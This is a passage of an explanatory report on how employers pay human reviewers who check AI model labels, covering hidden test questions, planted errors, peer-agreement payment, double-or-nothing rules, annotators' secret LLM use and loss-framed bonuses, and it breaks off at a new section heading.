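Employers seldom know the right answer to every item a reviewer handles, but they can hide a few items with known answers among the rest and tie pay to how well the reviewer does on them.

### How employers make and use test questions

Experts usually make test questions by labeling a small set of items. In their review of earlier research in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues also describe generating questions automatically and asking experts to confirm answers that workers have already given. Workers who score well on test questions might earn a bonus, while those who score poorly might get a warning or be removed from the job.

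One rule of thumb, from research on estimating things like product prices, is to set the number of test questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That means ten for 100 labels and 100 for 10,000. The employer also needs a large enough pool of test questions, because workers come to recognise those that keep reappearing.

Most test questions stay hidden, but an employer can also tell workers straight after each one whether they got it right. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried this on Mechanical Turk, where they asked workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. Some photographs had as many as 14 faces, and workers' accuracy fell as the number rose. Of the five remedies the researchers tried, only the visible test questions raised quality. The other four were adjusting pay to the amount of work, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting up the task and having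 workers improve on earlier answers.

Testing people both at the start and throughout worked better than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved the results further. In the best version, boxes were 7.5% more accurate than with no visible tests. Bonuses may therefore improve accuracy more when workers can see how they are doing. However, these workers drew boxes without seeing model labels, so they couldn't pass a test by clicking "accept".

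### Why ordinary test questions miss careless acceptance

When people label from scratch, anyone who clicks at random will fail a lot of test questions. In label review, each test question comes with a model label that is usually right, so a reviewer who accepts every label will still pass.

Suppose an employer hides ten randomly chosen test questions in a batch of 100 labels and pays a bonus to anyone who gets all ten right. As in the earlier examples, checking a label carefully catches 80% of errors and takes effort worth 2 pence, so checking the whole batch takes effort worth £2.

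| Model's error rate | Chance of passing by accepting everything | Chance of passing by checking everything | Bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 82% | £4.27 |
| 1% | 90% | 98% | about £26 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.8% | about £250 |

The test works reasonably well for the poor model and hardly at all for the good one. The employer could use only items that the model got wrong, but with the model that has a 1% error rate, experts would have to check about 1,000 labels to find ten. It is much easier to take an item whose answer is known and put a wrong label on it.

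### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues build their payment scheme on such planted errors, which they call sentinel tasks. For each item, the employer's software deliberately shows a wrong label with probability ρ. If the reviewer corrects a planted error, the employer pays a bonus *b*. Reviewers know ρ and *b* but not which items have planted errors, so they have to decide how carefully to check each item without knowing whether it could earn them a bonus.

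An employer who doesn't control the model can add items the model is known to get wrong. Yin and colleagues consider this less satisfactory because it changes the mix of material in the dataset.

The reviewer's best level of effort satisfies

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here *e* is effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ(b) is the value of the bonus to the reviewer, which is *b* for someone who values every pound equally. q′(e) is how fast the chance of catching an error rises with effort, and c′(e) is how fast the cost of effort rises. A reviewer keeps trying harder until the gain from a little more effort, on the left side, equals its cost, on the right.

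The condition does not include the model's own error rate, *p*. Pay now depends on errors that the employer plants at a fixed rate, so the impossibility theorems about paying for accuracy do not apply to this scheme.

Suppose the reviewer either checks an item properly or not at all. Checking is then worthwhile if *ρ* × *q* × *b* ≥ *c*, where *ρ* is the share of items with a planted error, *q* is the chance that a check catches the error, *b* is the bonus for catching it, and *c* is the reviewer's cost of checking an item. If *ρ* is 5%, *q* is 0.8 and *c* is 2 pence, the bonus has to be at least 50 pence. The employer pays a 50 pence bonus on 4% of items, an average of 2 pence an item, however often the model is wrong. Rewarding every correct label instead would cost about £2.50 an item for a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

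Planting fewer errors means reviewers spend less of their time on items whose answers the employer already has. The average bonus per item stays the same, but each reviewer's earnings become less predictable.

| Share of items with a planted error | Bonus for each one corrected | Average bonus per item | Chance of no planted errors in 100 items | Items reviewed to get 1,000 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
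| 1% | £2.50 | 2p | 37% | 1,010 |
| 5% | 50p | 2p | 0.6% | 1,053 |
| 20% | 12.5p | 2p | almost none | 1,250 |

These bonuses are too small if reviewers can check half-heartedly. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the chance of catching an error rises in proportion to effort, while the cost of effort rises with its square. If catching 80% of errors still takes 2 pence of effort an item, catching 40% takes only half a penny. With a 50 pence bonus, a reviewer who catches 80% earns an average of 2 pence an item, which only covers the effort. One who catches 40% earns a penny and comes out half a penny ahead. The bonus has to be £1 to make catching 80% the best choice. This doubles the average cost to 4 pence an item, which is still far cheaper than paying for accuracy.

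The scheme removes most of the excess pay, but rare errors remain expensive to find. Each real error caught with the 0.1% model costs £25 in effort.

### Reviewers who reject everything

Yin and colleagues assume that a reviewer never changes a right label to a wrong one, so their analysis doesn't account for an easy way to cheat in a yes/no task. Someone who clicks "Incorrect" on every item corrects every planted error and earns 2.5 pence an item for no effort. A careful reviewer earns 2 pence an item, which is only enough to make up for the effort. With the model that has a 1% error rate, the reviewer who rejects everything would make 99% of the real labels wrong.

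The employer therefore has to reward people for leaving right labels alone as well. Suppose 5% of items carry a planted error, another 5% are test questions with a right label, and each correct decision on either kind earns 50 pence. The averages per item are:

| What the reviewer does | Earned on planted errors | Earned on right labels | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0p | 2.5p | 0p | 2.5p |
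| Rejects everything | 2.5p | 0p | 0p | 2.5p |
| Checks everything | 2p | 2.5p | 2p | 2.5p |

At a bonus of 50 pence the three choices are equally good, and any larger bonus makes checking the best. The model's error rate still doesn't matter. The bonuses now cost 4.5 pence an item instead of 2 pence, but the employer could recover some of that by lowering base pay, because even a careless reviewer can expect 2.5 pence an item in bonuses.

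The problem is smaller when reviewers have to supply the right answer. With 16 categories, as in the distorted-photograph experiment, someone who rejects every label and picks another at random will correct only about one planted error in 15. But having to supply an answer can discourage people from objecting, as it did with the greenhouse-gas tables.

### Keeping planted errors realistic

A reviewer who can tell planted errors from real ones can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. The bonus also encourages honest reviewers to look for the kinds of mistake that earn it. With the greenhouse-gas tables, an employer who planted only mistyped figures would pay out most of the bonuses and learn almost nothing about whether reviewers understood the reporting rules. The best source of planted errors is probably the model's own past mistakes, sampled in roughly the proportions in which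 it makes them.

Planted errors also make the model look worse than it is. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and the employer plants errors on 5% of items, reviewers see a wrong label on about 6%. Some may start to distrust the model and change labels that were right. Even if reviewers caught 80% of the model's errors, changing an extra 1% of the right labels would leave the dataset slightly less accurate than with no review. Telling reviewers the model's real error rate might help.

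Reviewers will miss some planted errors. If they miss one in five, 1% of all items will still carry a wrong label planted by the employer, about five times as many as the model's own remaining errors. The employer knows the right answers and can restore them, as long as a record of which items were planted stays with the data when it passes between companies.

Airport security has used planted targets for years. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. The reasoning is similar, since real weapons are very rare and people tend to miss more of the things they search for when those things are rare. This practice is good evidence that planting targets is practical in routine work, but weaker evidence for a bonus scheme, because screeners search each bag without a suggested answer and have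 reasons other than a bonus to take care. The simulated dips in the Planet Hunters experiment were also planted targets, but the researchers used them only to measure accuracy, not to set pay.

### Simulated reviewers and a divided budget

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on simulated reviewers, not real people, using two existing datasets. One came from a survey of American voters' opinions after the 2020 election and the other covered the structure of proteins. The simulated reviewers chose their effort according to the formula, so the results cannot show whether real people would respond to the bonus in that way, learn to recognise planted errors or reject everything. The risk of people rejecting everything is relevant to the survey data, where every label was one of two options.

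The simulations tested a way of dividing a budget. Suppose an employer wants to know what share of voters approve of a message. It has a model's label for every voter and can afford to have people review some of those labels. The method uses the reviewed labels to estimate the error in the model's labels and corrects the overall figure accordingly. Planted items don't count towards the correction, so money spent on them gets more effort from reviewers but no new information about the voters.

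The employer has to choose which items to send for review, how many errors to plant and how large a bonus to pay. Yin and colleagues show that the chance of sending an item for review should be proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on it. An item with four times the expected squared error should be twice as likely to be sent. In one of their worked cases, with the planting rate fixed, the best bonus makes average bonus payments equal to base pay.

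In the simulations, this method cost about 80% less than the alternatives for an equally precise estimate with the survey data, and about 70% less with the protein data. These savings may be overstated. In the published outline of the procedure, the cost of each review includes base pay and the expense of making planted errors, but not bonuses, which are as large as base pay under the paper's formula. If the simulations also left out bonuses, the true savings could be as low as 60% and 40%.

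### Choosing good test questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a task for which test questions are harder to write. People who help train language models often choose the better of two responses to the same request. Thoughtful people can disagree about which is better, so a wrong answer to a test question may not be a sign of carelessness.

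In their model, an employer announces a payment rule and an annotator then chooses a level of commitment, from answering at random to answering with full care. The employer cannot see this level but can estimate it from the test questions by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the level that makes the observed answers most probable. For example, suppose a fully committed annotator always answers two-option test questions correctly and an uncommitted one guesses. Someone who gets nine out of ten right probably knew eight answers and guessed the other two, one of them correctly, so the estimated commitment is 80%. If the estimate passes a threshold, the annotator earns a bonus on top of base pay.

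More test questions make the estimate more reliable, but they improve the scheme more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. If annotators always worked equally hard, the chance of a good one failing by bad luck would drop very quickly as the employer added questions. But a sensible annotator who is almost certain to pass will ease off until passing is less certain. When the employer adjusts the rule to keep effort at the desired level, the chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where *n* is the number of test questions. Going from ten questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 4.5. Liu and colleagues recommend somewhere between a few tens and a hundred questions.

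They also say that a good test question should have a clear answer, so that a mistake signals carelessness rather than a difference of opinion, and should look like the other items, so that people can't save their effort for the tests. To find clear cases automatically, they use a *reward model*, an AI system trained to predict which response people will prefer, and pick the pairs it is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human one more than 90% of the time for the most confident tenth of pairs.

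This method would need to change before it could work for label review. A model is mostly right about the items on which it is most confident, so a reviewer who saw its label could pass the test by accepting it. Putting a wrong label on such an item would catch someone who wasn't reading at all, but the mistake would often be obvious, and a reviewer might find it at a glance.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, who saw no suggested answers. Each person read nine pairs of chatbot responses to questionable requests, such as how to cyberbully a classmate anonymously, and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants saw test questions that looked like all the others, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction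 to select a particular response to get the bonus.

The researchers then compared how people who passed and people who failed did on the remaining seven questions:

| Test questions | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic test questions are better at identifying good annotators. That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show it. Even if half of each group had passed, the four-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about five points, so chance alone could easily produce it. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It tested how well the questions identify good annotators, which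 is useful for deciding whom to keep.

### Double or nothing

Reviewers can sometimes help most by saying they are unsure, so that the employer can pass the item to someone else. Paying for each right answer discourages this, because a guess might earn money and skipping earns nothing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment that makes it worthwhile to skip when unsure.

In one example, a worker answers a set of questions that includes three hidden test questions. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for every test question the worker gets right. Skipping a test question leaves the reward unchanged, and getting one wrong reduces it to zero.

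| Result on the three test questions | Payment |
|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 20 cents |
| All skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong | Nothing |

A worker with 40 cents at stake and one question left can skip it and keep the 40 cents, or answer it and end up with 80 cents if right and nothing if wrong. If the worker is 70% sure, answering is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 cents on average, so it is better than skipping. At 40% sure, answering is worth 32 cents, so skipping is better. The two are equal at 50%. An employer who wants people to answer only when they are more certain can set a higher threshold *T*, so that each right answer multiplies the reward by 1/*T*. With a threshold of 80%, a right answer raises the reward by a quarter.

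Shah and Zhou prove that this rule, under which a worker loses everything for one mistake, is the only one that meets two conditions. Workers must always do best by answering when their confidence is above the threshold and skipping when it is below, and someone who gets every attempted test question wrong must receive the minimum payment. The rule also pays very little to people who guess. With two options per question, someone who guesses all three has a one in eight chance of earning 80 cents, an average of 10 cents. A scheme that added up separate rewards for each question, with the same maximum payment and threshold, would pay that person an average of 40 cents.

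Shah and Zhou tested the idea on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per right answer, 35 worked under double or nothing with a skip option, and 35 stated how confident they were and earned a related payment. Workers with the new payments made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower cost. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote on the five multiple-choice tasks, the skip option usually led to fewer errors, often half as many or less.

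The workers on ordinary pay had no skip button, so some of the improvement may have come from the button rather than the payment. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that people fully understand a payment rule after a few short tasks.

Double-or-nothing pay alone does not make people check a good model's labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a reviewer who accepts all three test labels can expect 77.6 cents, compared with 79.5 cents for one who checks them and has an 80% chance of catching each error. Combining this pay scheme with planted errors would work better. If the three test questions always included at least one wrong label and one right one, a reviewer who accepted everything would earn nothing. In a yes/no task, so would a reviewer who rejected everything. But the combination would also penalize honest reviewers. With two planted errors and an 80% chance of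 catching each, a careful reviewer who never skipped a question would lose the whole reward 36% of the time.

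## Payment when no right answer is known

Test questions need a right answer, and many labels don't have one that everybody accepts. People can reasonably disagree about whether a post is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better. An employer can still pay reviewers based on how their answers compare with other reviewers', which is called *peer-agreement payment*.

### Paying people to agree

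The simplest scheme pays a reviewer for matching a colleague. It works badly when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 5% of posts are toxic, and reviewers who read carefully judge 90% of posts correctly, making their mistakes independently. Two careful reviewers agree on 82% of posts. A reviewer who answers "not toxic" every time without reading agrees with a careful colleague on 86%. At 10 pence a match, the careful reviewer averages 8.2 pence a post and the careless one 8.6 pence.

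The *peer truth serum* pays more for agreement on a rarer answer. In a simple version, a reviewer who matches a colleague earns

payment = k ÷ (share of all reviewers' answers that are the same as this one)

where *k* is a fixed sum. In the example, careful reviewers answer "toxic" 14% of the time. If *k* is 10 pence, two reviewers who agree that a post is toxic earn 71 pence each, and two who agree that it is not earn 11.6 pence each. A careful reviewer now averages 12.5 pence a post, while someone who always gives the same answer averages 10 pence, whichever answer it is. Reading is worthwhile if it takes effort worth less than 2.5 pence. The employer has to calculate the shares from the current batch, because with fixed shares a whole team that answered "toxic" every time would earn 71 pence a post.

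Under the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, reviewers give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 20% will call a post offensive and 30% do, "offensive" scores well. Holding an opinion is some evidence that other people hold it too, so reviewers should expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common their own view is. This gives them a reason to answer honestly. A scheme of this kind was one of the two that improved quality in Shaw, Horton and Chen's comparison.

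### How to describe the rule to workers

Few crowd workers will work through such a formula. Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested whether a plain-English description could replace it. On Mechanical Turk, 1,135 workers each read ten tweets and chose the author's main emotion from 20 categories, "No emotion" or "Other emotion". They saw no model labels. Each worker earned 50 cents and could qualify for a 10-cent bonus.

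The researchers described the bonus in six ways, two of them based on the peer truth serum. One of these offered the bonus for answers that were "more surprisingly common with other workers than collectively predicted", and the other for answers that "both agree with those of other workers and at the same time novel". The remaining four offered it for extra effort, accuracy according to experts, approval by professors, or simply agreeing with other workers. Half the workers got tweets with an obvious emotion, and the other half got harder ones that were sarcastic or confusing, or that contained negated emotional words.

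The description made no significant difference on the easy tweets. On the hard ones, workers who read the "agree" and "novel" wording agreed with their peers more than any other group. The "surprisingly common" wording led to less agreement, perhaps because it is unclear what workers should do. The request for extra effort led to the least.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the better wording. Its advantage over the "surprisingly common" version was barely significant (p = 0.045), and it was one of many comparisons. The researchers also treated the workers' most common choice as the right answer, so their measure of correctness depends on agreement. On that measure, the better wording significantly beat only the request for extra effort. Every group was offered a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether any of the descriptions was better than flat pay.

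### What happens when everyone sees the same label

Peer-agreement payments rely on reviewers having no easy way to agree except by judging the item, but a visible model label gives them one. Suppose the model in the toxicity example is also right 90% of the time, and every reviewer accepts its labels. They agree on every post without reading any. Their answers still vary from post to post, as informed answers would, so the peer truth serum pays them an average of 20 pence a post, compared with 12.5 pence for careful reading. A single reviewer who accepts every label while everyone else reads carefully earns the same 12.5 pence as the others, with no effort. The Bayesian truth serum has a similar weakness, since reviewers who expect their colleagues to accept the label can predict their colleagues' answers without reading the post.

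A more sophisticated scheme, *correlated agreement*, also fails. It compares how often two reviewers agree on the same item with how often their answers match across different items. Someone who always answers "not toxic" agrees equally often in both cases and scores zero. But reviewers who copy the AI's labels, which vary from item to item, agree much more often on the same item than across different ones, so they score highly without checking anything.

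Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a version that gives credit only for agreement beyond what a model's label predicts. They designed it to catch workers who secretly use an LLM, but it should suit visible labels at least as well, because the employer then knows exactly which label each reviewer saw. It works as follows:

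1. Sort the items by the model's label, for example into posts it called toxic and posts it called not toxic.
2. Within one of these groups, take an item that the reviewer and a colleague both answered. Add a point if they agree.
3. Take a different item from the same group that the colleague answered. Subtract a point if the colleague's answer to it matches the reviewer's answer to the first item.
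4. Repeat this for many items, average the results within each group, and combine the groups in proportion to their size.

Reviewers who accept every label give the same answer to everything in a group, so they gain a point in step 2 and lose it in step 3. Careful reviewers earn a positive score because they sometimes disagree with the model on the same posts. With two possible answers, reviewers agree when they give the same one, but with more than two, the method first uses the data to find which pairs of answers tend to occur together and counts those pairs as agreement.

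The table applies each scheme to the toxicity example. The last two columns show the average score per 100 posts.

| What all the reviewers do | Simple agreement, 10p a match | Peer truth serum | Correlated agreement | Agreement beyond the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 8.2p | 12.5p | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Always answer "not toxic" | 10p | 10p | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every model label | 10p | 20p | 24.1 | 0 |

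Most of the 4.5 points come from posts the model labelled toxic, because about two-thirds of those labels are wrong. If the model were right 99% of the time, careful reviewers would score only 1.1 points per 100 posts. To cover 2 pence of effort per post, the employer would then have to raise the payment from about 44 pence a point to about £1.85. The scheme stops paying people to copy the model, but rewarding care still costs more as errors become rarer.

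The method can also reward other shortcuts. Two reviewers who reject the label on every post containing a swear word will agree more than the label alone would explain, without judging whether any label is right. If the screen shows the model's confidence, they could both reject every label below 60%. The employer can sort the items by confidence as well, but can't anticipate every such cue. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method resists workers who sometimes copy the model or answer at random. Resisting more elaborate strategies requires stronger conditions, which did not hold in their data.

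Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing labels from crowd workers, who had judged whether comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, or which of two chatbot answers was better. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters, including some who submitted GPT-4's labels, and measured how often each method scored a real worker above a cheater, where 50% is no better than chance. On the chatbot comparisons, the figure was 85% for the new method, 70% for correlated agreement and 65% for simple agreement. On toxicity, the figures were 91%, 89% and 60%.

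No one was paid under the scheme in these tests, so the tests show that it can identify simulated copying but not that it makes real people more careful. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the scheme could reward shared human mistakes on tasks where models are much better than people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related score, which credits an answer that helps predict another participant's answer, but applies it to language models rather than paid reviewers.

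### Annotators who secretly use a model

Hiding the model's label doesn't ensure independent answers, because annotators can consult a model themselves. The newest estimates of how many do so come from surveys with written answers, not from labelling. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged people who admitted using an LLM or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used LLMs when summarising texts.

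The difference between the platforms is too large to be chance, but the exact figures are uncertain because nobody knows who used a model. Some people who ticked "yes" may have been clicking at random. The figures may also overstate the problem for labelling, because many of the people Xu and Malkin flagged had apparently used a model for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves. Only 67.4% of them answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried got it right.

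LLM use is harder to detect in labelling than in writing, because choosing a category leaves no pasted text or writing style to examine. Even for written answers, researchers rely on doubtful signs. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed LLM use, and 28 of those 44 gave unusually fast work as a sign. Yet the people Xu and Malkin flagged were slower than the others, with a median of ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the 44 researchers had withheld payment, and 17 had rejected submissions. When researchers do this on such unreliable evidence, some honest workers will lose pay.

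Attempts to stop workers from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the share flagged for AI use fell from 8% to zero, but with groups of 50 the drop could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced LLM use, but 29% of the answers were then irrelevant or just "yes" or "no".

If a worker secretly uses a language model, a bonus can't make the model more accurate. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 LLMs on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and copying distorted text. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the models were told there was no payment and 68.6% when they were promised 50 cents for each correct answer. A bonus may still give the worker a reason to check the output or choose a better model, and picking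 the best model for each task would have raised accuracy to 93.1%. But a bonus also makes using a model more profitable, since running any of the models cost much less than its correct answers would earn at a typical piece rate.

Belotti and colleagues suggest using this result for detection, by giving people similar tasks with and without a bonus and looking for those whose performance doesn't change. That would be risky in label review, because the bonuses in the greenhouse-gas and fact-checking experiments barely changed the accuracy of groups who were probably doing most of the work themselves.

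An employer also has to decide whether workers' use of a model is a problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people with LLM tools produced better preference data than people working alone, particularly on questions with objective answers. But if the employer wants to know what people find offensive or helpful, a model's answer can't replace theirs. Allowing and recording model use on factual items seems more sensible than a general ban.

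### Paying people for their preferences

Comparing annotators with each other can be unfair when they have good reasons to disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies people who choose the better of two chatbot responses. Companies often have an expert check some of these choices. Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some items twice and measuring how often each person makes the same choice both times.

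Suppose that in every pair of responses, 70% of people would prefer one and 30% the other. A careful annotator and an expert with ordinary tastes will then agree only 58% of the time, while an annotator who flips a coin on half the items will agree with the expert 54% of the time. If careful annotators make the same choice 95% of the time when they see a pair again, the annotator who flips a coin on half the items will do so only 72.5% of the time. To tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the employer would need about 1,700 expert checks or about 25 repeated items.

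Real preferences are often this unclear. Liu and colleagues calculate that, even under optimistic assumptions, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 items per annotator on three of four existing datasets. Far fewer would be enough on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner.

They also compare two ways of paying for consistency, a threshold bonus and linear pay. Annotators who dislike risk want extra pay to make up for the chance of losing money through bad luck, so both schemes cost the company more than paying for care it could observe directly. When the number of repeated items rises from 10 to 100, this extra cost shrinks about tenfold under linear pay, but under a threshold bonus it shrinks as slowly as it does with test questions. No contract reduces it at a faster rate than linear pay. These results come from theory and simulations based on real preference data,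 and the researchers did not test the payments on people.

The main weakness is the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response is consistent, and so is someone who remembers their earlier choices. Swapping the order of the two responses would catch people who always pick the first one, but not those who always pick the longer one.

Reviewers can fake consistency even more easily when they see the model's label, because they only have to accept the same label twice. To prevent this, an employer could show the opposite label the second time. Reviewers who accept every label would then contradict themselves, while those who judge for themselves should mostly repeat their first answer. This would work like a planted error, except that the employer wouldn't need to know the right answer. The label will sway some honest reviewers when the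 choice is close, so it would be fairer to base pay on many repeated items than to punish a single reversal.

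## Gain and loss framing of pay: the theory and the evidence from other work

An employer can also change how it describes a payment without changing the amounts. A *gain frame* presents the payment as a bonus to earn, while a *loss frame* presents it as money the worker already has and can lose by making mistakes. If the loss frame makes people more careful, the employer gets better work for the same pay. Researchers have tested this in factories, schools, car dealerships, online typing jobs and university laboratories, though none of these workers were checking a model's labels.

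### Loss aversion

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory*, an account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge what they get against a reference point, such as what they already have, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Psychologists call this *loss aversion* and write λ for the ratio of the two weights. In its simplest form, someone with a reference point *r* who receives *x* values the outcome at

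- x − r, if x is at least r
- λ × (x − r), if x is less than r

With a λ of 1, gains and losses count equally. A person with a λ of 2 gives a £2 loss the same weight as a £4 gain, and would turn down a coin toss in which they could win £3 or lose £2. Researchers often estimate λ from choices like this one.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the loss aversion coefficient, λ, at 2.25 in 1992. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The blog post *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) lists two smaller reviews with lower estimates. One covered 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and estimated λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical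 model. The other, by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, covered 17 studies of gambles and estimated it at 1.31.

Some researchers doubt that λ is a stable feature of people. Walasek and Stewart found in 2015 that loss aversion could disappear or reverse when they changed the range of gains and losses in the gambles they offered. Critics objected that the groups had faced different gambles, but a later analysis of only the gambles all groups had seen still found a strong effect of context. Loss aversion also often shrinks or vanishes when people learn the payoffs through repeated experience, or when stakes are small, although researchers still disagree about small stakes. Label review usually involves small sums and a lot of repetition, so an average λ from other settings may be too high for it.

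### The same pay in two descriptions

Suppose a reviewer's batch of labels has to pass a quality check. One contract pays £5, plus £2 if the batch passes. Another pays £7 and takes £2 back if it fails. The table shows how each contract feels to someone with a λ of 2 whose reference point is the starting sum.

| | £5, plus £2 for passing | £7, minus £2 for failing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after a pass | £7 | £7 |
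| Pay after a fail | £5 | £5 |
| How a pass feels | +£2 | 0 |
| How a fail feels | 0 | −£4 |
| Average with a 50% chance of passing | +£1.00 | −£2.00 |
| Average with a 70% chance of passing | +£1.40 | −£1.20 |
| Value of raising the chance from 50% to 70% | 40p | 80p |

If it takes effort worth 60 pence to raise the chance of passing from 50% to 70%, this reviewer will make the effort only under the loss frame.

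The calculation assumes that people care only about gains and losses, but they presumably also care how much money they end up with. De Quidt (2014), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, gives these two concerns equal weight. In that model, the better chance of passing is worth 80 pence under the gain frame, with 40 pence for the money and 40 pence for the pleasure of a gain. Under the loss frame it is worth £1.20, with 40 pence for the money and 80 pence for avoiding a loss. The loss frame is therefore 1.5 times as motivating as the gain frame, rather than twice as motivating.

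The size of the advantage depends heavily on λ:

| Estimate of λ | Extra motivation if only gains and losses count | Extra motivation if the money itself counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart) | 31% | 16% |
| 1.96 (Brown and colleagues) | 96% | 48% |
| 2.25 (Tversky and Kahneman) | 125% | 63% |

De Quidt's model also predicts that workers will dislike loss-framed jobs. With a 70% chance of passing, the reviewer earns £6.40 on average under either contract, but the gain-framed contract feels like an average gain of £1.40 and the loss-framed one like an average loss of £1.20. To make the loss-framed job equally attractive, the employer would have to add £2.60 to the base pay, which is more than the £2 that depends on the check. An employer who needs to recruit reviewers should therefore prefer the gain frame.

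### When workers compare their pay with what they expect

All of this assumes that the wording of the contract sets the reference point. In Kőszegi and Rabin's influential theory, people instead compare what they get with what they expected. The two contracts pay the same for every result, so a worker who understands them should expect the same pay from both.

Suppose the reviewer expects £6.40. A pass then feels like a gain of 60 pence and a fail like a loss of £1.40, which counts as £2.80 with a λ of 2. The gap between them is £3.40, so raising the chance of passing from 50% to 70% is worth a fifth of that, or 68 pence, under either contract. The wording makes no difference, even though the reviewer is still loss-averse. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) also point out in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* that paying a bonus in advance cannot create a framing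 effect in models of this kind.

People may well judge their pay against the wording at first, then increasingly against what they expect to earn as they gain experience. A new reviewer might think of the £7 as theirs, while one who has failed three checks in ten will have learned to expect about £6.40. De Quidt suggests that this adjustment could explain why employers rarely use penalties in long-term jobs, even though penalties often do better in short experiments.

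### Letters to factory workers

The experiment that made loss-framed pay popular took place at a consumer electronics factory in Nanjing, China. *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (Hossain and List, 2009) followed 165 workers for about six months. Most worked in teams that made products such as DVD players, and 21 were inspectors who checked products individually. All earned a fixed wage, and the bonus was 80 yuan a week, more than a fifth of the highest-paid worker's weekly salary.

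Under the gain frame, a letter told workers they would receive 80 yuan for every week their average hourly output reached a target. Under the loss frame, the letter announced a "salary enhancement" that would fall by 80 yuan for every week below the target. The factory paid the money at the same time under both frames, so only the wording differed. Teams worked under one frame for four weeks and then switched to the other, so the researchers could compare each team's performance under the two frames.

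Teams produced about 1% more under the loss frame. The difference was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for week-to-week changes, and it did not fade over the eight weeks. The inspectors, whose job was closer to label review, did better under the loss frame in some analyses and under the gain frame in others, but none of these differences was statistically significant. There were so few inspectors, however, that the experiment could easily have missed a 1% effect.

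The bonus affected productivity more than its wording did. In seven of the eight sets of workers, productivity was higher with a bonus than without one, by as much as 18%. Hossain and List also estimate that hiring workers to produce the same additional output would have cost the factory about 7% more.

One possible reason wording affects teams more than individuals is that workers don't want to be the person who costs colleagues their money. Another is that a larger group is more likely to include at least one very loss-averse member, who might push the others. Age and experience may also matter, because the team workers were younger and newer to the factory, and within the teams the framing effect was weaker where workers were older or had been there longer.

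Before the experiment, the factory began recording which inspector had passed each faulty component, and told the inspectors. Neither frame changed the share of defects they missed, but the bonus rewarded speed, so the experiment did not test whether a loss frame makes inspectors more careful when their pay depends on accuracy.

### Teachers who had to pay money back

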